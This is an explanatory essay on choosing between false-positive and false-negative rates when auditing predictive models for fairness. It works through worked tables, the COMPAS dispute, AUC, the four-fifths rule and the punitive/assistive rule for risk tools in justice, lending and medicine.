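# Choosing between false-positive and false-negative rates when auditing a predictive model for fairness

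## The error rates an audit can compare

A fairness audit of a predictive model checks whether the model works equally well for different groups of people. Courts, lenders, employers and welfare agencies use such models to predict, for example, whether a defendant will commit another offence or a borrower will repay. A model makes a false positive error when it predicts an outcome that does not happen, and a false negative error when it fails to predict one that does. An auditor has to decide which of these errors to compare across groups. The choice can change the audit's conclusion, because a model may make one kind of error equally often in every group and the other kind far more often in one of them.

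### Scores, thresholds and flags

A predictive model usually first produces a score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of the outcome for a given person. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) uses pretrial release as a running example. The model estimates an arrested person's chance of being arrested again if the judge releases them, based on a summary of their criminal history and some basic demographic facts.

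A score settles nothing until someone draws a line across it. That line is the threshold: the model flags everyone whose score is at or above it. To be flagged is to be put forward for whatever action follows, which might be detention and might be a housing grant. (A judge or caseworker can still overrule the flag. An audit of the model counts the flags; an audit of the whole process would count what the judge did.)

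Whoever runs the programme may set the threshold by weighing the harm from each kind of mistake. Often the budget determines it instead, as Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) point out in *Aequitas*, which describes their open-source audit toolkit of the same name. An agency that can afford 240 home visits ranks everyone by score and visits the top 240, so the threshold is the 240th person's score.

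The positive class is the outcome that a model's "yes" stands for, whether or not that outcome is good for anyone. Google's *AI Outside In* replaces "false positives" and "false negatives" with "false alarms" and "missed targets", on the grounds that even professionals find the standard terms confusing. The terms are even more confusing when the same task can be coded in two ways. A lender, for example, can build a model to predict either default or repayment. If the model wrongly marks a borrower who would have repaid as a bad risk, that error is a false positive in the default model and a false negative in the repayment model. Readers of an audit therefore need to know which outcome the modeller coded as positive before they can interpret the error rates.

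### One table and five rates

An auditor typically picks a measure, computes it separately for each group, and treats a gap between the groups as a sign of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls this disaggregated evaluation and argues that such a gap is a less reliable sign than it looks. Most common measures are calculated from one small table.

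Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have some outcome, such as a disease or a loan default. The share who have it, here 20%, is the base rate. The model flags 240 people, and 160 of them have the outcome.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 true positives | 80 false positives | 240 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 760 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

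The bottom row shows people's actual outcomes, which would be the same under any model. This model's predictions are in the right-hand column. The model misclassifies 120 people, and there are five common ways to express those errors as a rate.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 40 ÷ 200 | 20% | Of the people who have the outcome, what share did the model miss? |
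| False-positive rate | 80 ÷ 800 | 10% | Of the people who do not have the outcome, what share did the model flag? |
| False discovery rate | 80 ÷ 240 | 33.3% | Of the people the model flagged, what share do not have the outcome? |
| False omission rate | 40 ÷ 760 | 5.3% | Of the people the model did not flag, what share have the outcome? |
| Total error rate | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12% | Of everyone scored, what share did the model get wrong? |

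Depending on the denominator, the same 40 missed people give an error rate of 20% or 5.3%, and the same 80 false alarms give a rate of 10% or 33.3%. The total error rate combines both kinds of mistake, so it can be equal for two groups even when the model mostly misses people in one and mostly raises false alarms in the other.

Three of the rates have complements that people quote more often. Recall (also called sensitivity, or the true-positive rate) is one minus the false-negative rate, here 80%. Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, here 66.7%. Accuracy is one minus the total error rate, here 88%. As Mitchell and colleagues note, two groups that are equal on a rate are also equal on its complement, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the groups are exactly equal can use either.

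An audit needs one of these four-cell tables for each group. An audit of three groups therefore has three tables and three values of the rate the auditor picked.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the table came from a threshold of 0.5, and the agency raises it to 0.7. The model then flags 150 people and is right about 110 of them. It misses 90 of the 200 who have the outcome, so the false-negative rate rises from 20% to 45%, while the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the agency lowers the threshold to 0.3 instead, the model flags 300 people and is right about 184. The false-negative rate drops to 8% and the false-positive rate rises to 14.5%.

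The counts are invented, but the trade-off they show is general. Lowering the threshold keeps everyone already flagged and can only add more people. Each added person either has the outcome, which removes a false negative, or does not have it, which adds a false positive. So as long as the scores stay the same, changing the threshold can reduce false negatives only at the risk of adding false positives. Reducing both requires a model whose scores better separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. The trade-off is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, an online text, calls the point that a user picks on the curve the operating point.

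The total error rate changes little with the threshold. It is 13.2% at 0.3, 12% at 0.5 and 13% at 0.7, although the model misses more than five times as many people at 0.7 as at 0.3.

Each rate in the table therefore applies to one threshold, a point Google also makes in its teaching material on accuracy, precision and recall. An audit at a threshold of 0.5 is poor evidence about an agency that acts at 0.7, so an auditor has to find out which threshold the agency actually uses.

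### The selection rate, which needs no outcomes

An auditor needs to know who really had the outcome to compute any of the five error rates, but not to compute the selection rate. The selection rate is the number of people flagged divided by the number scored, here 240 out of 1,000, or 24%, and an auditor can compute it on the day the model goes into use. Mitchell and colleagues give this as one reason for its appeal, because the public can see a racial gap in detention rates, whereas measuring the gap among people who would have committed no crime requires knowing outcomes that may be poorly measured or never observed.

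An auditor who compares only selection rates learns nothing about the model's mistakes. If 20% of one group and 30% of another have the outcome, a model that made no errors would flag those same percentages, so its selection rates would be unequal. Saleiro and colleagues also list a measure that is easy to confuse with the selection rate, the share of all flagged people who belong to a given group. That share depends on the group's size, so a large group can make up most of the people flagged even if its members are no more likely than others to be flagged.

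### Stating the gap

Once each group has its rate, the auditor needs a way to say how far apart the rates are. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a case with synthetic data on job applicants. The model predicts who gets hired, so "flagged" means selected for the job, and a false negative is an applicant who was hired in the data and whom the model would turn down. For the 1,200 applicants in the test data, the rates were:

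| | Women | Men | Non-binary applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 14.9% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| False-positive rate | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| False-negative rate | 26.1% | 18.9% | 35.7% |

An auditor can state the gap as a difference, the highest rate minus the lowest, or as a ratio, the lowest rate divided by the highest. If all groups have the same rate, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. The selection rates in the table have a difference of 11.8 percentage points and a ratio of 0.48. Auditors often compute the ratio against a fixed reference group instead, and the ratio can then exceed 1. Saleiro and colleagues suggest using as the reference the largest group, the group with the lowest rate, or a historically favoured group.

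Measuring gaps by difference and by ratio can give different answers about which is worse, as it does in this table. By difference, the false-negative rates are much further apart (16.8 points against 3.3), so the chapter calls the false-positive rates relatively similar. By ratio, the false-positive rates are further apart (0.41 against 0.53). Both calculations are correct, but when rates are low, even a small difference can produce a ratio far below 1.

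Low rates in small groups are also sensitive to single errors. The 2.3% for non-binary applicants is two people out of 88, and one more false positive among them would have raised the ratio from 0.41 to 0.62.

The most common cut-off for a ratio is the "80% rule", or four-fifths rule, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In the hiring example, women are selected at 66% of the men's rate and non-binary applicants at 48%, so both groups fall below the cut-off.

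Audit software applies the 0.8 threshold well beyond hiring. Saleiro and colleagues use it for any measure, including error rates, and accept a ratio to the reference group between 0.8 and 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8). Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to another open-source toolkit, objects that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, and that even there a failed test doesn't establish illegal discrimination on its own. The objection seems right about the rule's authority, since nothing in the 1978 rule concerns error rates. An auditor who uses 0.8 for them should therefore defend it as a borrowed convention.

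The rule's standing in US employment law is now also in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, while the statute that lets workers sue over unequal effects stays in force.

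The 0.8 cut-off can give different results for recall and the false-negative rate, even though the two carry the same information. The difference between two groups is the same size on either measure, but the ratio is not. In the hiring example, the model has a recall of 73.9% for women and 81.1% for men, a ratio of 0.91, which passes. The false-negative rates for the same applicants are 26.1% and 18.9%, a ratio of 1.38, which fails. An auditor who reports only "within the 80% rule" therefore omits the choice of measure that produced the result. Printing each group's rate next to the ratio fixes this.

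## How a total error rate hides a gap between groups

The total error rate can hide a gap between groups, although it is an obvious first measure to compare because it counts every mistake once.

Take a group of N people with a base rate of b. Then b × N people have the outcome, and the model misses a share of them equal to the false-negative rate. The other (1 − b) × N people do not have it, and the model flags a share of them equal to the false-positive rate. Add the two counts of mistakes, divide by N, and N drops out:

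total error rate = b × false-negative rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate

The total error rate is an average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, weighted by the base rate. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the equivalent formula for medicine, where the weights are the numbers of ill and healthy people in the study. Researchers can therefore change a test's overall accuracy just by enrolling more patients with the disease.

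### Opposite gaps cancel

Suppose a model scores two groups of 1,000 people, each with a base rate of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 200 |
| False negatives | 40 | 100 |
| False positives | 80 | 20 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Total error rate | 12% | 12% |

The model misses 50% of the people with the outcome in group B but only 20% in group A. Among people without the outcome, it wrongly flags 10% in group A and 2.5% in group B. The total error rates are equal because 20% of each group has the outcome and 80% does not. The 30-point gap in false-negative rates therefore adds 6 points to group B's total (0.2 × 30), and the 7.5-point gap in false-positive rates adds 6 points to group A's (0.8 × 7.5).

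I chose these numbers to cancel exactly.

Gaps between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates rarely cancel exactly in the total error rate, but partial cancellation should be common. If one group's scores run lower than another's, a single threshold misses a larger share of that group's members who have the outcome and wrongly flags a smaller share of those who don't, so the two gaps run in opposite directions.

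When base rates differ, the total error rate can also show a gap between groups that have the same false-positive and false-negative rates. A model with a false-negative rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups has a total error rate of 13% in a group with a base rate of 10%, and 19% in a group with a base rate of 30%. An auditor who compared only the totals would report a six-point gap.

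### Rare outcomes

When few people have the outcome, the false-negative rate has little effect on the total error rate. At a base rate of 2%, missing every case adds only two percentage points. If a model finds every case in one group and none in another, and has a false-positive rate of 5% in both, its total error rates are 4.9% and 6.9%.

A useless model can even have a lower total error rate than a useful one. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 2%, a model that flags nobody makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. A model that finds 16 of the 20 cases but raises 49 false alarms makes 53 errors and is 94.7% accurate.

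### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example of similar total error rates hiding a large gap between groups is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that its mistakes were mostly of different kinds for the two groups.

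For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, kept only the people scored before trial, and matched them to court and jail records. A person counted as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS's developer labels medium or high, as a flag. Their tables cover 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

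| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,696 | 2,454 | |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 | |
| False positives | 805 | 349 | |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 | |
| False-positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 19.7 points |
| Total error rate | 36.2% | 33.0% | 3.2 points |

The false-positive and false-negative rates each differ between the groups by about 20 points, but in opposite directions, and the total error rates differ by about three. As a share of everyone scored, false positives were 7.6 points more common among Black defendants and false negatives were 4.4 points less common, a net difference of 3.2 points.

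ProPublica's figures for similar accuracy, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, measure precision (the share of flagged people who did reoffend), not total accuracy. The tool was slightly more precise for Black defendants, but its total error rate was slightly lower for white defendants.

The company, then called Northpointe, published a critique in reply. Its complaints included that ProPublica had inflated the false-positive rate by counting medium scores as flags, not just high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the company's own user guide describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies, and that the disparity was starker with high scores alone. With only high scores counted as flags, the false-positive rates were 16% and 5%. The ratio between the groups grew from about two to about three, but the difference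 shrank from 21 percentage points to 11.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had neglected the base rates of reoffending, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. ProPublica replied partly with likelihood ratios (recall divided by the false-positive rate), which were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It took these to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but this is inconsistent with its own precision figures. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending from a group's starting odds, which were lower for white defendants.

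The company's main defence was that COMPAS is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to about the same chance of rearrest for both races. *Bias in the Machine?* describes both sides' criteria as technically defensible but mathematically incompatible when base rates differ. Whether the gap was unfair is a separate dispute. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false-positive rates are no evidence of unfairness.

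*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the two-year sample behind these counts had inflated the share of people who reoffended. The share was 45.1% in ProPublica's data and 36.2% after correction. The error rates and overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy changed little because the false-negative rate (37.4%) and the false-positive rate (32.4%) across all defendants were close together, so changing their weights made little difference to the average.

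ProPublica ran the same analysis on a separate COMPAS score for violent crime, a much rarer outcome. In that sample, 11% of people committed a violent offence within two years. The tool's total error rate was 30%, so flagging nobody would have produced far fewer errors. The false-negative rate was 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants, but missed cases added 5.3 percentage points to the total error rate for Black defendants and 5.7 to the rate for white defendants. The gap in false-negative rates therefore had almost no effect on the comparison of total error rates, which mostly reflected false positives.

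### Pooled figures and small groups

A total error rate pooled across the whole population hides even more, because it averages the groups' total error rates, weighted by group size. If a model misclassifies 10% of a majority group of 9,000 people and 30% of a minority group of 1,000, the pooled rate is 12%, which is close to the majority's rate but far below the minority's. In the COMPAS data, the pooled false-positive rate of 32% doesn't match the rate for either Black defendants (45%) or white defendants (23%).

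Very small groups have little effect on the pooled total error rate. The Aequitas documentation lists 18 Native American defendants in the same data. If COMPAS had been wrong about all 18 instead of none, that rate would have been a quarter of a percentage point higher.

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, note that a medical model's average performance across all patients can mask poor performance in a subgroup. They assessed 63 fairness measures and advise against comparing overall accuracy between groups, partly because it does not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

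Breaking results down by group can mislead when some groups are tiny. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) measured the widest gap in error rates between any two groups in the COMPAS data. For one model the gap was 1.000, the largest possible, but it fell to 0.296 without the groups that had fewer than 30 test records. Those groups held just 8 of the 1,235 records. An auditor should therefore report how many people each group's rate is based on, and be wary of any gap that depends on a handful of them.

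### Why similar AUCs do not rule out a gap

Developers of risk scores often report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC uses no threshold, so it measures how well a model ranks people rather than the accuracy of the flags an agency acts on.

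*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) points out that Northpointe relied heavily on AUC in its reply to ProPublica. ProPublica had itself found nearly equal concordance, a measure related to AUC for data that follow people over time, at 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. The tool ranked people about equally well within each race, but its error rates at the threshold differed by 20 percentage points between the two groups.

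For example, one group might have four people without the outcome, who score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four people with it, who score 4, 6, 7 and 8. If each person with the outcome is paired with each person without it, the one with the outcome scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. If every score in a second group is two points higher, the order is the same, and so are the AUC and the whole ROC curve. But if an agency flags everyone who scores 5 or above, the first group has a false-positive rate of 25% and a false-negative rate of 25%, while the second has rates of 50% and 0%.

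Northpointe presented similar ROC curves for Black and white defendants, and ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed away real differences. Even identical curves would not have shown that the two groups had the same false-positive and false-negative rates, because one threshold can fall at a different point on the curve for each group.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes a measure called xAUC, which compares people across groups. In the example, people in the second group who have the outcome always score higher than people in the first group who don't, so the xAUC is 1. Comparing people in the first group who have the outcome with people in the second who don't gives 0.75. Matos and colleagues advise against using xAUC for now, citing a lack of clear motivation, implementation detail and clinical validation.

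Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that AUC equals one half plus an average, over all possible cut-offs, of recall minus the false-positive rate. Nobody uses most of those cut-offs. In one example, a lender can fund three loans and chooses between two models. The model with the higher AUC (0.80 against 0.72) ranks a defaulter among its top three applicants, while the other model's top three all repay.

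Each group's score distribution also determines how much weight each cut-off gets in a comparison between groups. Baranovski proposes comparing recall minus the false-positive rate under the policy actually in use. That solves the averaging problem, but the subtraction still lets one kind of error offset the other. On ProPublica's counts, the result is 27.2 points for Black defendants and 28.8 for white defendants, which looks like near-parity. To see the COMPAS gap, an auditor has to compare the two rates separately.

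AUC also doesn't measure precision, which is how often a flag is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that AUC stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer, although precision can change a great deal. COMPAS had a concordance of 63.6% for crime in general and 65.1% for violent crime, but its flags were correct for 61% of the people flagged for crime in general and only 20% of those flagged for violent crime.

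Matos and colleagues nevertheless recommend comparing AUCs between groups, because different clinics may choose different thresholds. That seems reasonable for a developer who does not yet know how others will use the model. But an auditor of a tool already in use can find out its threshold and calculate each group's error rates at that threshold. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues add that choosing a model by AUC first and setting thresholds afterwards tends to hide the policy question of how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

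### Measuring the disagreement between measures

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to quantify how much fairness measures conflict when applied to the same model. Alsayed tested FaceNet, a face-recognition model used to determine whether two photographs show the same person, on a standard collection of face photographs. A false positive here is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. The collection has no demographic labels, so Alsayed split people into four groups by the first letter of their names. The results therefore show how the measures behave but provide no evidence about racial or gender bias.

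Alsayed's disagreement index compares measures in pairs, averaging how differently they score and rank the groups. Zero means perfect agreement, and there is no fixed maximum. The index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28, and from 1.05 to 0.99 for a second model, ArcFace. Alsayed concludes that reporting a single measure is not enough. At higher thresholds, the gap in false-positive rates approached zero while the gap in false-negative rates approached one, so an auditor who checked only false-positive rates would have found almost no gap between groups.

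The index is weaker evidence than it appears. In the study's table, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy, false-positive rate and false-negative rate. But the printed formula does not reverse accuracy, where high is good, before comparing it with error rates, where high is bad. Ranking the table's raw values and applying the formula gives an index of about 0.9, even though the order is identical. Much of the reported disagreement may come from this mismatch.

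The table's figures for the best group are also inconsistent. They include a false-positive rate of 5%, a false-negative rate of 3% and an accuracy of 90%. An accuracy of 90% means a total error rate of 10%, but the total error rate is a weighted average of the other two error rates, so it must lie between 3% and 5%.

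## Deciding which error harms the people affected

Which group appears worse treated can depend on whether the auditor compares false-positive or false-negative rates. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, Black defendants had the higher false-positive rate and white defendants the higher false-negative rate. To decide which gap matters, the auditor has to know what the court or agency does to the people it flags.

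### The choice, step by step

1. Name the action that follows a flag. "Risk assessment" is too vague. "The judge holds the person in jail until trial" is an action.
2. Describe what happens to someone the model wrongly flags, and to someone it wrongly misses.
3. Work out who bears each harm: the person scored, the organisation that runs the model, or someone else.
4. Pick the error that harms the people scored.
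5. Translate that error into the model's own labels, which depend on the outcome the developer coded as positive.
6. Write down the choice and the reasons for it before computing any group's rates.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a proposed procedure for auditing clinical risk models, answers similar questions for three hospital predictions. One is whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Discharge planners read this score in the last days of a patient's stay, and a high score brings home nursing visits, earlier follow-up appointments and help with medication. A patient the model misses goes home without that support, so an infection or a medication problem may go unnoticed. A wrongly flagged patient takes up nursing time and goes through unnecessary follow-up. *KAISEN* gives priority to the false-negative rate on the grounds that a false positive "only wastes resources".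 That is slightly too strong, since the paper also lists the burden on patients, but a few unneeded appointments are a much smaller harm than a preventable death.

The third step is easy to skip because organisations tend to notice their own costs first. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* uses the example of a model that predicts which students will graduate. If a student drops out after the model predicted graduation, the university's graduation rate falls, so the university bears a cost from the false positive. If the university uses the model to choose whom to admit, a false negative costs a capable applicant a place. The university may reasonably consider its graduation rate when it sets the threshold, but that cost is no reason for a fairness audit to compare false positives. (The student who drops out may have debts and no degree, which would be a reason.)

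The last step guards against choosing a measure because it gives the preferred answer. An auditor who had already seen the COMPAS rates could support either conclusion about which group fared worse by choosing the false-positive or the false-negative rate.

### One forecast used for detention and for support

Forecasts of rearrest show most clearly why the action taken on a prediction matters. Courts use them to decide whom to detain, but *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes one meant to direct help. The researchers built it with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanour cases, to find people likely to have a new case or jail booking within six months. Staff would prepare a plan for each flagged person, such as diversion into social services instead of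 ordinary sentencing, and use it only if the person came back with a new case.

| | Detention before trial | Advance support plan |
|---|---|---|
| What a flag leads to | The judge may hold the person in jail | Staff prepare a plan in case the person returns |
| Person wrongly flagged | Loses their liberty, although they would not have been rearrested | Never returns, so nobody uses the plan |
| Person wrongly missed | Goes free, and any victim of a new offence bears the harm | Returns and finds no plan ready |
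| Error that harms the person scored | False positive | False negative |

Rodolfa and colleagues accordingly treated false negatives as the error that matters for fairness and false positives as wasted staff effort.

Suppose Broward County had used its COMPAS flags to offer support of this kind. The auditor would then compare false-negative rates and find white defendants worse off, because the tool missed nearly half of the white defendants who went on to reoffend. ProPublica's analysis found Black defendants worse off with the same scores, threshold and outcomes.

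An audit therefore provides evidence about a model in a particular use. Rodolfa and colleagues recognise that their system could do harm if the wrong agency used it, and they worked with the organisations involved to prevent that. If prosecutors used the same list to seek longer sentences, an audit of who missed out on support would provide almost no evidence about whether the new use was fair.

### The punitive/assistive rule

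Saleiro and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general rule. The auditor should compare false positives if the action could hurt the people flagged, and false negatives if it mostly helps them.

They also recommend looking at false positives when the action is very expensive. That makes sense for managing a budget, but it mixes the agency's costs with harm to the people scored. A home visit that helps a family is assistive even if it is expensive for the agency. And if the agency can't visit every family in need, each wasted visit could have gone to one of those families, so the harm already appears among the false negatives.

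Software documentation now repeats the rule. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, the guide to an audit toolkit called Guardian AI, calls a model assistive if it selects applicants for job interviews and punitive if it marks loan applicants as high-risk. The rule still works if the lender predicts repayment instead of default. A positive prediction then leads to approval, so the action is assistive and the auditor counts false negatives, the borrowers who were wrongly refused. The same borrowers would be false positives in a model that predicts default.

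The guide warns that nobody can fully automate the choice of measure, and its own table supports that warning. The table lists equal total error rates as suitable for assistive uses without explaining why, even though a total error rate can hide the false negatives that the guide tells users to worry about.

### The Fairness Tree

Before they released Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues tested it with data scientists and policymakers. Both groups complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on which one suited their problem. In response, the team worked with policymakers to design the Fairness Tree, a flowchart for choosing a measure. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), written for people who build and commission the city's models, uses the tree and explains each branch.

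The user first decides whether they care about who gets selected or about the model's mistakes. A user who cares about selection then chooses between selecting equal numbers from each group and selecting the same share of each group, known as equal selection rates.

A user who cares about mistakes must next decide whether to trust the labels (the recorded outcomes), because error rates based on unreliable labels are also unreliable. If the labels are unreliable, the tree recommends counterfactual fairness, which means checking whether the decision about a person would have been different if they had belonged to another group. This requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about the person, and the City of Amsterdam notes that people rarely agree on one.

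If the labels are good enough, the user classifies the action as punitive or assistive. For an assistive action, the user also considers whether the programme can reach most people in need or only a small fraction of them. Finally, the user decides which people they are most concerned to treat equally.

| Action | People of most concern | Measure to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone in the group | False positives ÷ group size |
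| Punitive | People who receive the action | False discovery rate |
| Punitive | People who should not receive it | False-positive rate |
| Assistive, reaching most people in need | Everyone in the group | False negatives ÷ group size |
| Assistive, reaching most people in need | People who receive no help | False omission rate |
| Assistive, reaching most people in need | People who need help | False-negative rate |
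| Assistive, reaching only a small fraction | People who need help | Recall |

The punitive/assistive question settles which mistakes to count, and the questions after it settle what to divide them by.

The tree is a good way to start a conversation between a data scientist and an official, as its designers intended, but it is weaker as a procedure for an independent auditor. Saleiro and colleagues designed it from the decision-maker's point of view, and describe the question of whether an action helps or hurts people as a friendly way of asking which errors the user cares about more. These are separate questions, because whether a programme helps the people it flags is a matter of fact, and the official who runs it may be wrong about it. The tree also has no branch for an action that helps some of the people it reaches and burdens others.

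### Equal opportunity

Researchers in computer science reached a similar idea from the other direction, by starting with the outcome that earns a benefit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, first define equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates. They then propose a weaker requirement for cases where one outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the person's group, with 1 standing for the advantaged outcome. A model satisfies equal opportunity if

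P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Each side of the equation is one group's recall. In lending, the equation means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan regardless of group. The definition doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. A model that made no mistakes would always satisfy the definition, but it might not select each group at the same rate.

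People often shorten equal opportunity to "equal recall", which is right only if the positive class is the outcome that brings the benefit. If a lender's model predicts default, equal recall means only that the lender is equally good at refusing defaulters in each group, and equal opportunity requires equal false-positive rates instead. The original paper uses both codings, giving "default on loan" as an example of an outcome early on and "not defaulting on a loan" when it defines equal opportunity.

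The same translation works for rearrest. When the forecast guides detention, the benefit is release, and it should go to people who would not be rearrested, so equal opportunity again means equal false-positive rates. When the forecast guides support, rearrest is the outcome that brings the benefit, so equal opportunity means equal recall. "The outcome that brings the benefit" is clearer here than "advantaged", because being rearrested is not an advantage. Rodolfa and colleagues describe equal recall in their programme as equality of opportunity.

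Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because an auditor can check it using only the predictions, the outcomes and the groups. Those three columns don't show which outcome brings a benefit, so the auditor still has to find out what the action does.

### When a false positive is a missed disease

Auditors can most easily mistake which error rate captures the harm when the model's positive class is a good outcome. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines models that read chest X-rays. One label these models predict is "no finding", meaning that the image shows no disease. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

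The researchers considered what would happen if a hospital used such a model to decide which patients a clinician sees first. A sick patient whom the model calls healthy goes to the back of the queue and may wait too long for treatment. A healthy patient whom the model calls sick still sees a clinician, who can use other evidence to correct the diagnosis. The researchers therefore judged missing a disease to be the worse error and compared the false-positive rate for "no finding" across groups, which they called the underdiagnosis rate.

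Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show disease and 700 do not.

| | Disease present | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports no finding** | 45 | 644 |
| **Model reports disease** | 255 | 56 |

The model misses 45 of the 300 sick patients, or 15%, and raises a false alarm for 56 of the 700 healthy ones, or 8%. If "sick" is coded as the positive class, 15% is the false-negative rate and 8% is the false-positive rate. Coding "healthy" as positive swaps those names but leaves the figures unchanged.

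| | Positive class is "no finding" | Positive class is "disease" |
|---|---|---|
| Missed disease, 15% | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
| False alarm, 8% | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |

When the model flags a patient as "no finding", the patient waits longer, which is a burden for anyone who is ill. An auditor who considers that action will correctly compare false-positive rates. If the auditor instead reasons that triage is assistive, and that assistive actions call for false-negative rates, they would use the model's 8% and end up comparing false alarms.

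The mistake could reverse an audit's conclusion, because in the X-ray study the groups with high rates of missed disease generally had low rates of false alarms. Plain names are the best protection against it. Roy and colleagues use the term "missed-case rate" when they say which measure should take priority, and a hospital manager can understand that term without knowing how the model was coded.

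### Cases that strain the rule

The punitive/assistive rule works well when a flag has one effect on one person. Many real actions are messier.

False positives can do harm even when a model is used to offer help, if the help carries a stigma. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that predicts which patients of an HIV clinic will drop out of care, and classified the clinic's response as assistive. The model scores patients when they visit a doctor, so a wrong flag means an unneeded offer of help to someone already in the clinic, which seems harmless enough. If the clinic instead sent outreach workers to patients' homes, a wrong flag might reveal a patient's diagnosis to relatives or neighbours. The auditor would then have a reason to look at false positives as well as false negatives, even though the programme's purpose would be the same.

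Other programmes feel like surveillance to the people they flag, even though the people who run them see them as support. The Los Angeles plans are a possible example. Rodolfa and colleagues treat a false positive as a plan that nobody uses. For the person flagged, it could also mean that a prosecutor's office compiled a file on them when they had no open case and were never going to have another one. Whether people would mind depends on what is in the file, who can see it and how long the office keeps it. An auditor can find this out before deciding that false positives do no harm.

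A police department in the same set of Aequitas audits used a model to find officers at risk of a harmful encounter with the public, and offered the flagged officers training or counselling. Saleiro and colleagues examined both kinds of error, even though counselling sounds assistive. They don't explain why, but the decision seems right to me because an officer may well see a prediction of misconduct as a mark against them, however the department describes it.

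The police example also involves a third party, because a member of the public may suffer if the model fails to flag an officer. Harm to third parties doesn't always change which error to choose. An HIV patient who drops out of care is more likely to become seriously ill and to pass on the virus, so both harms come from a false negative.

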